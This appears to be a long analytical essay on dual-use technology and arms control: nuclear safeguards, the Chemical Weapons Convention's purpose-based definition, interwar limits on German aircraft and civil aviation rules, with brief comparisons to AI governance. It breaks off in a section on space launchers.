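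A rule based on purpose had failed because the two governments disagreed about what counted as peaceful. The NPT closes this gap for its members because it covers nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose, including one meant for digging a canal. Countries that export nuclear technology responded to the test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines require safeguards on listed exports such as reactors and reprocessing plants, and now also cover equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

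### Fuel for submarines

The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so it allows submarine reactors, for example. Most members without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their peaceful nuclear material but lets them take some out of safeguards for a permitted military activity such as naval propulsion. A narrower type of IAEA agreement covers only listed items but can rule out any military purpose.

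A country that wants to use the naval provision must tell the IAEA, promise not to use the material for explosives and agree on an arrangement with the agency. The arrangement sets out, as far as possible, how long or under what circumstances safeguards will not apply, and the IAEA reports it to its governing board. Safeguards resume once the material leaves the naval activity.

Submarine reactors are difficult to inspect because submarines spend months in hiding and navies keep their reactor designs secret. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, so a single reactor can hold several significant quantities. Australia and Brazil, which both belong to the NPT as countries without nuclear weapons, plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines. The arrangements these countries make would determine how much inspectors could still check.

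### Iran's 60 percent uranium

Iran is also an NPT member without nuclear weapons. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. If all of this was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, and 98 percent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material was already done. Iran's Bushehr power station runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. But the NPT sets no limit on enrichment, so the level alone did not break the treaty.

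On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its non-proliferation obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, in a campaign that the United States joined.

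Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Reuters reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March that it believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency has not been able to check. Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including Bushehr, which they inspected in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

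On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any Security Council action, so a response is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Moving the enriched uranium out of the country also seems unlikely, because the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled it out, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

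Inspectors could use the accounting to estimate Iran's uranium in detail while they had access, but not to determine what Iran intended to do with it. The estimate became out of date as soon as access ended.

### Why countries accept inspectors

The regime works, to the extent that it does, because every route to a bomb needs uranium or something made from it, and inspectors can measure that material's weight and isotopic composition. The regime cannot rely on enrichment plants or reactors looking peaceful. The 1946 board thought control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron. Rich uranium deposits form only in special geological conditions, and uranium had few other commercial uses. Some proposals for AI would use advanced chips as a similar bottleneck, but chips have many more uses than uranium did.

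Inspection is also easier to tolerate because nuclear technology is not closely integrated with the rest of a country's armed forces or industry. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors therefore learn little about either. This helps explain why so many governments have accepted the kind of inspection that the 1946 board thought would cause constant friction.

Low integration does not protect information about the nuclear sites themselves. Inspectors who visit only those sites still learn where they are and what is in them, which an air force would need to know to bomb them. Iran's recent complaints point to this risk. In a letter to the IAEA, according to the Associated Press, Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Iran also refuses to discuss new inspections while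 the United States threatens further attacks.

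## Chemical weapons and a ban defined by purpose

Nuclear inspectors can track uranium because few other industries need it. The ingredients of chemical weapons are much more common. Manufacturers now use phosgene, the deadliest gas of the First World War, to make polyurethane foam for mattresses, and waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, therefore bans chemicals according to what people intend to do with them.

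The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but its ban is not limited to them. The annex that contains the schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", as the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders points out in The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, yet it is a chemical weapon whenever someone keeps it to gas people. Many people still think that the convention bans only a list. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, an article by Heydenrych in a chemists' magazine, gives chlorine as an example of a harmful chemical that the convention does not cover, then adds that the convention forbids the use of any toxic chemical purely to harm people.

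### Why negotiators turned to purpose

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several war gases had growing peacetime uses. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the committee thought the only practical limit was a ban on gassing cities. The diplomats overruled the committee and banned all use of gas in war, but the treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

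At a conference on the arms trade in May 1925, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". A technical committee consulted chemists and physiologists, who reported that peacetime industry used all the materials of chemical warfare every day. One expert saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that a trade ban would leave them at the mercy of countries that could make their own gas, as Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes.

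Burton's wording already depended on purpose, but no general treaty yet made gas warfare illegal, so a buyer could import chemicals for a dye works and then lawfully fill shells with them. The delegates dropped the export ban and agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but leaves countries free to make and store them.

The protocol forbade a purpose, and later negotiators built on that. League of Nations experts developed the idea over the next few years, and a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s contained the first complete version of what is now called the general-purpose criterion. That treaty failed, but the idea survived. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a similar clause but no inspectorate, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

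### What Article II says

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The treaty treats all such chemicals, and the precursors that react to form them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

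There are four permitted purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military activities that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by the purpose of the chemical, whether its user is civilian or military. An army may fuel its missiles with hydrazine, which is highly toxic, because it uses the hydrazine for energy and not as a poison. The sarin that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released in the Tokyo underground in 1995 was a chemical weapon by this definition, even though the cult was a civilian organisation.

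The definition also covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for use with those munitions. Each part counts as a chemical weapon on its own, so a country cannot avoid the ban by storing empty shells apart from the chemicals.

The condition about types and quantities matters because no one can directly check a country's intentions. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Justin Smith and the biologist Matthew Meselson gave an example in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Suppose a country stockpiles howitzer shells full of tear gas and says the gas is for its police. Such shells have no peaceful use, and police do not use artillery to control crowds. The army might need a few shells to train its own troops in protective gear, but not a stockpile. The stockpile fits no permitted purpose, so the shells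 are chemical weapons even if the country never fires one.

Chayes, Meselson and Smith were answering American officials who thought that, for tear gas, the convention restricted only use in war. On that reading, a country could lawfully fill any number of shells with tear gas. The text supports the three critics, because tear gas causes temporary incapacitation, which makes it a toxic chemical under the convention.

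### What the schedules do

The schedules determine what members declare and where inspectors go. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), explains that negotiators chose the chemicals by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a record as weapons or otherwise pose a high risk, according to guidelines reproduced by the OPCW (2019). Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with progressively more commercial use. Members also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, because many of these plants could switch products.

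| Group | Examples | What members declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard, ricin | Nearly all production; a country may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | For most precursors, sites that make, process or use more than 1 tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
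| Other organic chemicals | Methanol, acetic acid | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |

A chemical's place in the schedules does not determine whether a particular batch is a weapon. For example, one of the nitrogen mustards in Schedule 1 is also a licensed treatment for a skin cancer, so a hospital that holds an amount suitable for treatment has a medicine rather than a weapon.

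### Chlorine at a waterworks and in a barrel bomb

Suppose a waterworks treats 50 million litres of water a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. It uses 100 kg a day, or about 3 tonnes a month. Chlorine is a toxic chemical, so the waterworks needs the exception. The chlorine is not a weapon because disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose, ordinary pressurised cylinders are the usual type of container, and a month's supply is a sensible quantity. If the same waterworks held 100 tonnes, enough for nearly three years, an investigator would have reason to ask why.

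Now suppose soldiers take one cylinder from the waterworks and pack it into a barrel with explosives, so that it will burst when a helicopter drops it. The chlorine has not changed, but it became a chemical weapon when the soldiers took it to poison people, before anyone loaded the helicopter. The barrel is a second violation, because someone designed it to release a toxic chemical.

The schedules do not distinguish between the two cases, because they do not list chlorine. It is not an organic chemical either, so a factory that makes only chlorine need not declare its production. According to Zanders, negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s left chlorine out because they did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again, and because industry handles too much of it to inspect, more than 55 million tonnes a year. If inspectors tried to account for chlorine as they do for plutonium, an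 error of one part in a million would come to 55 tonnes a year, enough to fill 550 cylinders of 100 kg each.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Within a year, people in rebel-held villages reported that helicopters were dropping chlorine. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW later blamed the government for several of these attacks. In 2023 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons.

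Under this criterion, the OPCW's members could treat the attacks as violations without amending the convention or adding chlorine to a schedule. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, after Assad's fall, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

Defining chemical weapons by purpose did little to prevent the chlorine attacks in Syria. The country had ordinary uses for chlorine and could lawfully keep it after giving up its declared chemical weapons stockpile. Evidence that the chlorine was intended as a weapon came mainly from the attacks themselves, including the cylinders, the damage to buildings and the victims' symptoms.

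### Novichok agents before and after listing

In March 2018, a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

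No schedule then listed the agent, but it was still a weapon under the general-purpose criterion because murder is not a permitted purpose. Zanders observed at the time that Russia tended to stress the schedules more than the criterion. That reading would favour any country with an unlisted nerve agent, because it could keep inventing agents that the schedules did not yet cover.

The omission did affect monitoring, because a laboratory could make small amounts of an unlisted agent without declaring it as a Schedule 1 chemical. In November 2019 the members agreed by consensus to add four entries to Schedule 1, and the change took effect the following June. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, counts 27 months between the first use of the agent and its listing.

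Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002, Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Three days later, Russian forces pumped a drug into the ventilation system and stormed the building. The drug killed more than 120 hostages. Russia's health minister said it was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid used in anaesthesia, and British government chemists later found two related drugs in samples from survivors.

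Russia had a plausible legal defence. Its security forces were freeing hostages on its own territory, and the convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement "including domestic riot control", which suggests that other kinds of law enforcement also qualify. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that using the gas had not violated the hostages' right to life, but that the poor planning of the rescue and medical care had. The court applied human rights law and did not decide whether Russia had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention.

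Six years before the siege, Chayes, Meselson and Smith had proposed a narrower reading, under which police could use a chemical's toxicity against people only if the chemical was a riot-control agent, with an exception for executions. The convention defines such an agent as an unlisted chemical whose irritating or disabling effects appear rapidly and disappear soon after exposure ends. An opioid that can stop people breathing does not fit that definition. But the convention never defines law enforcement, and it does not explicitly limit police to riot-control agents.

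In December 2021 the OPCW's members addressed this gap. They decided, by 85 votes to 10 with Russia opposed, that the convention's exception for law enforcement does not cover spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system. The decision interprets the convention without amending it, so a country that voted against it may still dispute the interpretation. It also covers only drugs in aerosol form.

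After the siege, governments disagreed about whether the drug had been used for a permitted purpose. Better inspections could not settle the question, because everyone already knew who had used the drug, where and why. Governments took 19 years to adopt an answer, and some still reject it.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Police may use tear gas on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The convention repeats this rule in Article I, which was already in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). Chayes, Meselson and Smith thought the negotiators added it to prevent a repeat of an older dispute, in which the United States had argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas. The rule has practical reasons too. Tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire, and troops under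 attack may mistake it for something deadlier and retaliate.

Ukraine has accused Russia of thousands of attacks with riot-control agents since 2022, often with grenades dropped from drones. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. Its experts had visited at Ukraine's request and had no mandate to say who was responsible. Later visits led to similar findings. Russia denies using chemical weapons and has made similar accusations against Ukraine.

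The purpose is much easier to judge here than in Moscow, because tear gas from a grenade dropped into a front-line trench is not being used for domestic riot control, whichever army dropped it. Investigators mainly have to establish what the chemical was, where it landed and who dropped it.

The United States said in May 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, and Dutch and German intelligence services agreed the following year. Farmers use chloropicrin to treat soil, and armies used it as a choking agent in the First World War. It is in Schedule 3, so it cannot legally count as a riot-control agent, even if soldiers use it as one.

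### The ban is wider than the inspections

OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) records how Carolyn Browne, the organisation's director of verification, described the inspection system. It starts with members' declarations, which her staff compare with earlier ones and with other countries' trade figures. Inspectors visit a small proportion of the declared sites each year to check whether the declaration is accurate and, at sites not supposed to handle Schedule 1 chemicals, whether any are present. A site that makes only unlisted chemicals below the thresholds does not appear in the declarations.

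Even for scheduled chemicals, declarations are incomplete. Members disagree about which chemicals and sites they have to declare, and exporters' and importers' figures often do not match. Browne also said that almost a third of members had yet to pass laws to enforce the convention, which has led to significant underreporting, including by some countries with large chemical industries. These laws matter even more for unlisted chemicals. The police are much more likely than an OPCW inspector to find chlorine that someone is storing for an attack, but they need a law that makes storing it for that purpose a crime.

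The same gap exists for tear gas, on a smaller scale. Members must tell the OPCW the name and structure of each riot-control agent they hold, but not how much they have or what it is packed in. An inspector could not tell from these declarations whether a member holds a police store of hand-held sprays or a stockpile of howitzer shells.

The convention does let any member look beyond the declarations by demanding a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. A government might hesitate to make such a public accusation or to reveal the intelligence behind it, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

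Inspectors who reach a suspicious site still have to infer intent. A large stock with no customers would suggest a weapons purpose, as would military containers, a filling line for shells or false records. Small amounts are much harder to judge, because a few grams of a nerve agent could be for testing protective clothing or for an assassination.

The convention has worked best where the weapons were large, finished and declared. Inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, ending with the last American munitions in 2023. An artillery shell full of sarin leaves little doubt about its purpose. The convention's record is much less certain for undeclared stocks and for ordinary chemicals that someone could quickly turn into weapons. Funding is now a problem too. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has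 stopped paying for work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

### Molecules designed with AI

In 2022, researchers showed that a commercial AI model for discovering medicines could also propose poisons. When they changed its goal, it suggested 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023). Some resembled known nerve agents.

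The result was less alarming than the number sounds, because the toxicity figures were predictions and the researchers did not make any of the molecules. A person who wanted to use one would still need to produce it, keep it stable and deliver it. But the experiment showed how quickly software can generate candidates that are not on any schedule.

The general-purpose criterion would cover any of these molecules made as a weapon, without an amendment. A design on a computer is harder to classify because Article II defines weapons as chemicals, munitions and equipment, and a computer file is none of these. A government that ordered the designs for a weapons programme would probably still break Article I, which bans the development of chemical weapons. The same file could help a drug company's chemists avoid dangerous side effects.

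The OPCW's temporary working group on AI, with 15 members from science and industry, met during 2025. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI can reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals and plan how to make them. The group is also concerned about automated laboratories that customers can operate over the internet. A customer might never buy the ingredients or touch the equipment, so authorities who monitor purchases would see only part of the activity.

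This would change the evidence of intent, which investigators have traditionally looked for in suspicious orders, stocks and machinery. The working group wants the OPCW to develop a list of warning signs that includes unusual searches on chemical design platforms. Private companies hold most records of these searches, and some platforms do not check who their users are. The group therefore recommends that the OPCW keep track of the companies that offer these tools and talk to them about the risks.

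Many of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. Software could turn declarations into searchable data and flag inconsistencies for staff to check. It could also predict the properties of poorly understood chemicals, including the four entries added to Schedule 1 in 2020, so that inspectors can choose suitable detectors and protective gear. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's deputy representative welcomed the report and a new post for an AI adviser.

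None of the 16 recommendations would change the definition of a chemical weapon. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thinks the organisation could contribute to certification standards for AI tools in chemistry. At the group's first meeting, Browne said that a system based on schedules may no longer be enough if new methods let people make chemical weapons in amounts below the declaration thresholds. Her staff have begun to explore choosing inspections by risk instead, but members have not agreed on what counts as a risk.

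## Aircraft between the wars and the attempt to tell airliners from bombers

In 1922 the victors of the First World War set limits on the speed, height and load of German aircraft, and treated any aeroplane that exceeded one of them as military. They were trying to avoid having to judge what each aircraft was for, as inspectors must do with chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Article 198 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping a military or naval air force. The treaty also banned Germany from making or importing aircraft for six months from January 1920, and the Allies later extended this ban. But nobody had defined a military aircraft, and most civil aircraft were old warplanes. In March 1921 the Allied control commission's list of approved civil aircraft in Germany had 135 entries, of which 122 were former military machines, according to Vocke's history of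 German aircraft registration, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (1981). In 1920 a British minister told Parliament that most of Britain's civil machines were also adapted war types (Hansard, 1920).

German companies evaded the commission in many ways. Some cut the approval stamps out of crashed aircraft and fitted them into better ones, and inspectors found spare engines behind false walls. By February 1922 the commission had counted 190 aircraft built or under construction in breach of the ban. About 100 were Junkers F 13s, which were small airliners. In May 1921, under an Allied threat to occupy the Ruhr, Germany had agreed to accept whatever definition of military aircraft the Allies chose. Junkers made suitcases and cutlery from its aircraft metal while Junkers waited for the definition.

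### The Nine Rules

The Allies delivered their definition, which British officials called the Nine Rules, on 14 April 1922 and lifted the building ban on 5 May. Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that July, gives the limits as Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary for air, described them.

| Feature | An aircraft was military if it exceeded |
|---|---|
| Speed | 170 km/h |
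| Ceiling | 4,000 metres |
| Load | 600 kg |
| Fuel | A set maximum, which limited range |
| Volume, for airships | 20,000 to 30,000 cubic metres, depending on the type |

A bomber has to carry a heavy load a long way, and it is safer if it flies high and fast. Airlines want most of the same things from their aircraft. A 600 kg load of bombs weighs about as much as eight passengers without luggage.

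The rules also classed an aeroplane as military if it could fly without a pilot or was suited to military fittings, both features that airlines had little use for.

A small Allied body, the Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee, enforced the rules. Manufacturers had to send it a description of each new design before building it, and its inspectors visited their factories. Germany also had to declare every aircraft factory, register all pilots and student pilots, and keep no more spare engines and parts than its civil aircraft needed. Vocke notes that the visits gave the Allies a good view of German designs, though they made surprisingly little use of it. A country that had not just lost a war might have refused to show its designs to foreign competitors.

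The committee applied the limits to existing aircraft too. The Staaken E 4/20, finished in 1920, was an all-metal airliner with four engines and room for 12 to 18 passengers. It could fly at more than 200 km/h, and the best fighters of the time were hardly faster. Its builders had to scrap it in November 1922. That month the committee also applied the rules to six wartime Rumpler biplanes that the national survey office used for aerial photography, although aircraft that old had long been obsolete for war.

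### What the limits did to German aviation

Felix Kasinger, director of the German aircraft manufacturers' association, complained that military and civil aircraft were not yet sharply distinguished. According to Papers Past's *German Aircraft*, he also argued that the limits would make flying more dangerous. The airlines' international association wanted an aircraft to cruise on two thirds of its power and keep the rest for bad weather. The power an aeroplane needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so one that reached 170 km/h at full power would cruise at about $170 \times (2/3)^{1/3} \approx 149$ km/h. Designers who wanted a faster service had to give up some of the reserve.

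Kasinger had an obvious interest in looser rules, and the industry grew even under the existing limits. Vocke's figures for new German registrations rise from 52 in 1922 to 175 in 1924 and 310 in 1925, although the last figure includes some aircraft that were only renumbered for a race. Much of this growth was in sports aircraft and small airliners. The limits did the most harm to large airliners, where designers were making the fastest progress.

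Junkers developed the three-engined G 24 in 1924. Only the version with three of the company's own L 2 engines could make money, but it broke the rules. Vocke describes how Junkers obtained approval for several weaker variants under the name G 23, then flew the powerful version on German routes with Swedish or Swiss registration. In September 1925 the transport ministry reprimanded the company because local partners had publicly christened "Swedish" aircraft after German places, including Dresden, and the *Dresden* became the *Diana*. The following April, a policeman in Hanover reporting a minor fault on one of these aircraft wrote that it belonged directly to Lufthansa and indirectly to a Swedish owner.

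Other companies had moved production abroad, at first to escape the building ban and with financial help from the German government. Dornier built flying boats in Italy that were too powerful for the German rules, and a German airline flew four of them between Danzig and Stockholm under Italian registration. Eynac had admitted in 1922 that German construction in neutral countries was a delicate point.

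The rules also bound only Germany. In 1923 a British aircraft entering Germany counted as civil if it was "designed for commercial use only, and not of a military type", while a German one had to meet the Allied limits (Hansard, 1923). The same aeroplane could therefore count as civil with British markings but military with German ones. Germany made use of this difference in 1924, when it told Britain that it would stop admitting any Imperial Airways aircraft that failed the Nine Rules (Hansard, 1924).

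### Why the Allies dropped the limits

The Allies had loosened the limits slightly by 1925, but in June of that year they confirmed that the limits still applied. By then, Vocke writes, they looked almost ridiculous. On 7 May 1926 Germany and five Allied governments signed a new agreement, which UK Parliament lists as *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926). It removed the limits on civil aircraft and kept the ban on military ones. Less than three weeks later, a G 24 with German markings opened the Berlin to Paris route.

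Vocke's reasons for the change include better relations between France and Germany and skilful German negotiation. Relations may have mattered more than the state of the technology, since the limits had been out of date for at least a year before the Allies dropped them.

Germany then issued its own regulations, which banned armour, weapon mountings, remote control and military training for pilots, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *German Holds Control of Air*. So the tests for military features survived in some form, but the limits on performance disappeared. Banning features was a weaker safeguard, because a factory could add a weapon mounting later.

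### The fear of converted airliners

Eynac thought in 1922 that Germany could soon have 5,000 to 20,000 commercial aeroplanes. According to Hansard (1922), Germany then had 225 available for civil transport, of which 100 were old military machines in bad condition. Even so, the possibility of turning airliners into bombers worried governments throughout the interwar period and made any general limit on air forces harder to agree on. If two countries scrapped their bombers, the one with more airliners might be left with the stronger air force.

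The fear was partly justified. The Junkers Ju 52, Lufthansa's standard airliner in the 1930s, also served as an early bomber in the new German air force, and Ju 52s helped bomb Guernica in 1937. But Junkers built the bombers as a separate version with bomb bays and gun positions. They were slow enough for modern fighters to catch easily, and the air force soon replaced them with aircraft designed as bombers. Germany had also prepared for rearmament in ways that no limit on airliners would have stopped. The RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe* mentions, for example, training at a secret base in the Soviet Union.

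### The Geneva proposals

Part V of the Treaty of Versailles presented German disarmament as a first step towards arms limits for all countries. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, finally opened a conference on such limits in Geneva in February 1932.

France proposed international ownership of large airliners. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) starts from the claim that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Under the plan, countries could keep small civil aircraft, but only international bodies called Air Transport Unions could own transport aircraft above a certain size. International companies would fly the routes with pilots from all the member countries, and the unions would divide aircraft orders among national industries. The League could requisition the whole fleet against an aggressor,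 and members would promise not to seize any of it.

This plan avoided the worst fault of the Nine Rules because it let airlines have aircraft as large and fast as engineers could make them, as long as no single country owned them. But someone still had to decide which aircraft were large enough to be covered. The French delegation suggested a limit on empty weight, left the number of tonnes blank, and conceded that a limit on engine power might also be necessary.

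France made this international service a condition of its other proposals for air forces, which would have put the most powerful bombers at the League's disposal. Germany wanted to go further on military aircraft, and in May 1932 it asked the conference's air commission to class all military aviation as offensive and either abolish it or put it under international control. The commission refused by 22 votes to 7, according to Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). Germany had no legal air force, so it would have lost very little under its own proposal. The French plan would have taken away Germany's large airliners, which were its main strength in the air.

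In July 1932 the conference adopted a resolution against bombing from the air. The supporting measures included publicity about civil aircraft and an international regime for those above certain limits (League of Nations, 1932). Britain then proposed abolishing military aviation if governments could find a way to control civil aviation. In February 1933 its delegate, Anthony Eden, told the conference that abolition was impossible without such control. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, objected that his country's geographical position made the proposed control neither feasible nor desirable (*Regulation of Aviation*, Papers Past).

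Britain's own proposals included an exception that would let it keep bombing rebels in remote parts of its empire. The exception remained in 1934, when the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, took a last plan for a bombing ban to the French foreign minister. The plan would have allowed police bombing in places such as north-west India and Morocco, and attacks on submarines. Time reported that the minister was unimpressed, since France had a large submarine fleet and bombers that could reach Berlin in under four hours.

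By then Hitler had withdrawn Germany from both the conference and the League, in October 1933. Germany had demanded the same rights as other countries, while France refused any solution that let Germany rearm. The talks petered out in 1934. In June 1935 a member of Parliament asked Eden whether he would try to revive the aviation plans. Eden saw no point until governments had reached a wider understanding, according to Hansard (1935).

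The conference would probably have failed over German rights even if airliners had been useless for war. But dual use made agreement harder, because governments could not decide the future of bombers without also deciding who would own or supervise airlines. The United States could object to the proposals for airlines whatever it thought of those for bombers.

### The Chicago Convention

In late 1944 delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to write rules for postwar air travel. Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main long-distance routes, but most other countries wanted to keep their own airlines. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the delegates signed that December, left ownership to each country and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to agree on common standards.

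Article 3 limits the convention to civil aircraft. It excludes "state aircraft", which include any aircraft used in military, customs or police services, whatever its speed, size or design. Classifying aircraft by use had precedents, including a British-German agreement (FCDO, 1928) that treated government aircraft as civil if the government used them only for commerce.

A Boeing 737 that carries holidaymakers is therefore a civil aircraft. The US Navy's P-8, which hunts submarines, uses the same basic airframe but is a state aircraft, so it needs special permission to fly over another country. The convention sets no limit on how many P-8s the navy may buy or what weapons they carry. Under it, members need only make sure that state aircraft fly with due regard for the safety of civil ones. The EU's AI Act likewise excludes systems used only for military purposes.

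This distinction between civil and military aircraft has lasted for more than 80 years, partly because governments have little to gain by cheating. A government that passed off a military aircraft as civil might get away with an illegal flight over a neighbour, but it would not evade a limit on its air force, because the convention sets none. The Nine Rules were meant to stop Germany from having an air force at all, which gave it a much stronger reason to cheat.

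Even a distinction between civil and military aircraft with modest aims can fail dangerously if people cannot tell which kind an aircraft is. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace at night, killing all 269 people on board. An American reconnaissance aircraft had flown in the area earlier, and the Soviet Union said the airliner was spying. The following year ICAO's members agreed to add a rule that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

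### How warplanes and airliners grew apart

The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, carried 21 passengers and cruised at around 300 km/h. It would have far exceeded the 1922 limits on speed and load, yet it was an ordinary airliner and no match for a fighter. The Allies could have raised the limits every few years, but each change would have needed a new negotiation. Any numerical threshold for AI would have the same problem. Higher limits would also have allowed Germany better bombers, as long as bombers and airliners needed similar performance.

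Vaynman and Volpe grade civil and military aircraft as easy to tell apart for the whole period since 1903. That is hard to reconcile with the approved list of 1921, on which nine in ten civil aircraft were former warplanes. They support the grade by pointing out that airlines in the 1920s wanted large aircraft that could carry heavy loads over long distances, while air forces wanted power and agility. This distinguishes airliners from fighters, but the airlines' requirements also describe a bomber. Their entry on aeroplanes does not discuss the Geneva talks, in which governments treated the similarity between airliners and bombers as a serious obstacle.

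The evidence that airliners and bombers could be told apart is much stronger for later decades. Airlines came to care most about comfort, safety and cost, while air forces paid for whatever would survive in combat. By the Second World War, fast fighters and radar had made converted airliners poor bombers, and during the Cold War air forces bought supersonic and then stealthy aircraft that no airline would want. Governments did not plan this separation, but it made later agreements easier. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited combat aircraft, and the 1991 START treaty limited heavy bombers, without restricting airliners.

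The separation between civilian and military aircraft never extended to transport planes. The US Army ordered thousands of DC-3s with stronger floors and wide cargo doors, called them C-47s, and used them to drop paratroops over Normandy in 1944. Armed forces and airlines still use versions of the same aircraft to move people and freight.

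## Space launchers and ballistic missiles

Airliners took decades to become distinct from bombers, but American and Soviet space rockets became distinct from missiles much faster. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7, a missile built to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. Less than 15 years later, the two governments agreed to limit long-range missiles without inspecting each other's space rockets.

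Newer rocket programmes are harder to judge. North Korea and Iran have both put satellites into orbit, and other governments still argue about how much those launches also served as missile tests.

### What the two rockets share

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to its target like a thrown ball. A space launcher also burns its engines for only minutes, but gives its payload enough sideways speed to keep circling the Earth. Both need powerful engines, light tanks and accurate guidance, and both drop empty stages on the way up so that the remaining engines have less to push.

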